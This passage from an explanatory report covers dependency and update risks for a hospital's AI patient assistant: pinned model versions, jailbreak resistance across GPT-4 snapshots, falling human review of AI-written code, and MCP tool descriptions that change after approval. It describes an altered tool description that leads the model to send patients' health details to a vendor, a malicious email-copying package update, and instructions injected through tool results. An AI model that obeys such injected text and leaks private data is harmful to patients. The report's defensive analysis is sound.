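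The hospital can prepare for this by negotiating a notice period and testing a replacement from another provider before it needs one. It should also have a fallback that uses no hosted model, such as sending patients an approved leaflet or passing their messages to staff. Rewriting the prompt for the successor may restore some of the old behaviour, but the new configuration needs its own tests.

### Pinned versions and security fixes

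A pinned version keeps its flaws along with its good behaviour. Sculley and colleagues recommend using a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the updated version, but warn that the copy may become outdated.

GPT-4's 2023 update shows why this choice can be difficult. Chen and colleagues also tested a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With the jailbreak, the March snapshot answered 78% of their sensitive questions and the June snapshot answered 31%. A company that stayed with the March snapshot to protect its formatting would also have kept the weaker defence against this jailbreak.

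How quickly the hospital should accept updates depends on the component. It should pin its prompts, index and models tightly, because updates to them can change many replies and a delay of a few weeks usually does little harm. Gateways and inference engines need security fixes sooner. For an urgent fix, the engineers could check where the package came from, run a short set of tests on doses, booking permissions and filter failures, install the fix, and then run the full set. Some projects also issue security fixes for older versions, which lets customers repair a flaw without accepting other changes.

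### Twice as many code changes

AI tools are increasing the number of updates that engineers have to manage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Active developers each proposed an average of 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

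This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. Developers also did not become noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But counting reversals misses many faults. Anthropic describes repairing its caching fault rather than reversing the change that caused it, so such a count might have missed one of the most serious faults in its report. It also doesn't measure whether anyone will be able to maintain the code in a few years.

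The number of reversed changes can grow even when their share of all changes stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reversals per developer rose by about 40%. More changes also mean more overlaps between them, and such overlaps made the faults in Claude Code hard to separate.

Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. This company encouraged AI use unusually strongly, but a wider study also links AI use with less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of about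 eight percentage points.

None of these figures measure how well coupled systems work when different companies change their parts. The hospital could ask its suppliers how they review AI-written changes, but its own tests of the complete assistant are better evidence.

### Tools that change after approval

Some AI agents choose their tools while they run, so their components can change from one message to the next. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model receives the descriptions as part of its prompt and uses them to choose which tool to call. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore count these lists as dependencies.

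The server can send a different description after the hospital has approved the tool. Suppose the hospital approves the booking tool with a description of it as returning a clinic's available appointments. The booking company later adds to the description a request for the patient's full message, to help it find a suitable slot. The model may then start sending health details to a company that needs only a clinic and a date, although nobody at the hospital has changed anything.

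The harness can guard against this by allowing only a fixed list of tools and storing a hash of each tool's description and inputs. If a hash changes, the harness blocks the tool until somebody has read the new text. A fixed list hardly restricts the hospital's assistant, which needs only one tool, but it would restrict a general-purpose agent more, since such an agent is useful partly because it can find new tools.

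Hashing a tool's description does not detect changes to its code. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious update to postmark-mcp, an outside developer's package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside email address. Comparing descriptions would not have revealed the new line. Blocking unfamiliar network addresses would not have stopped the copies, because they went out through Postmark's own service.

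Customers who had pinned an earlier version of the package were safe, since they ran it on their own machines. The hospital cannot pin the booking tool in this way because the tool's code runs on the booking company's servers. A tool's results can also contain harmful instructions, which enter the model's prompt even if the tool's description has not changed.

The hospital can limit the damage by having the harness build each booking request from a few permitted fields, so the model cannot add the patient's message. For a tool that sends email, engineers could regularly send test messages and compare the recipients in the mail service's log with the ones they intended.
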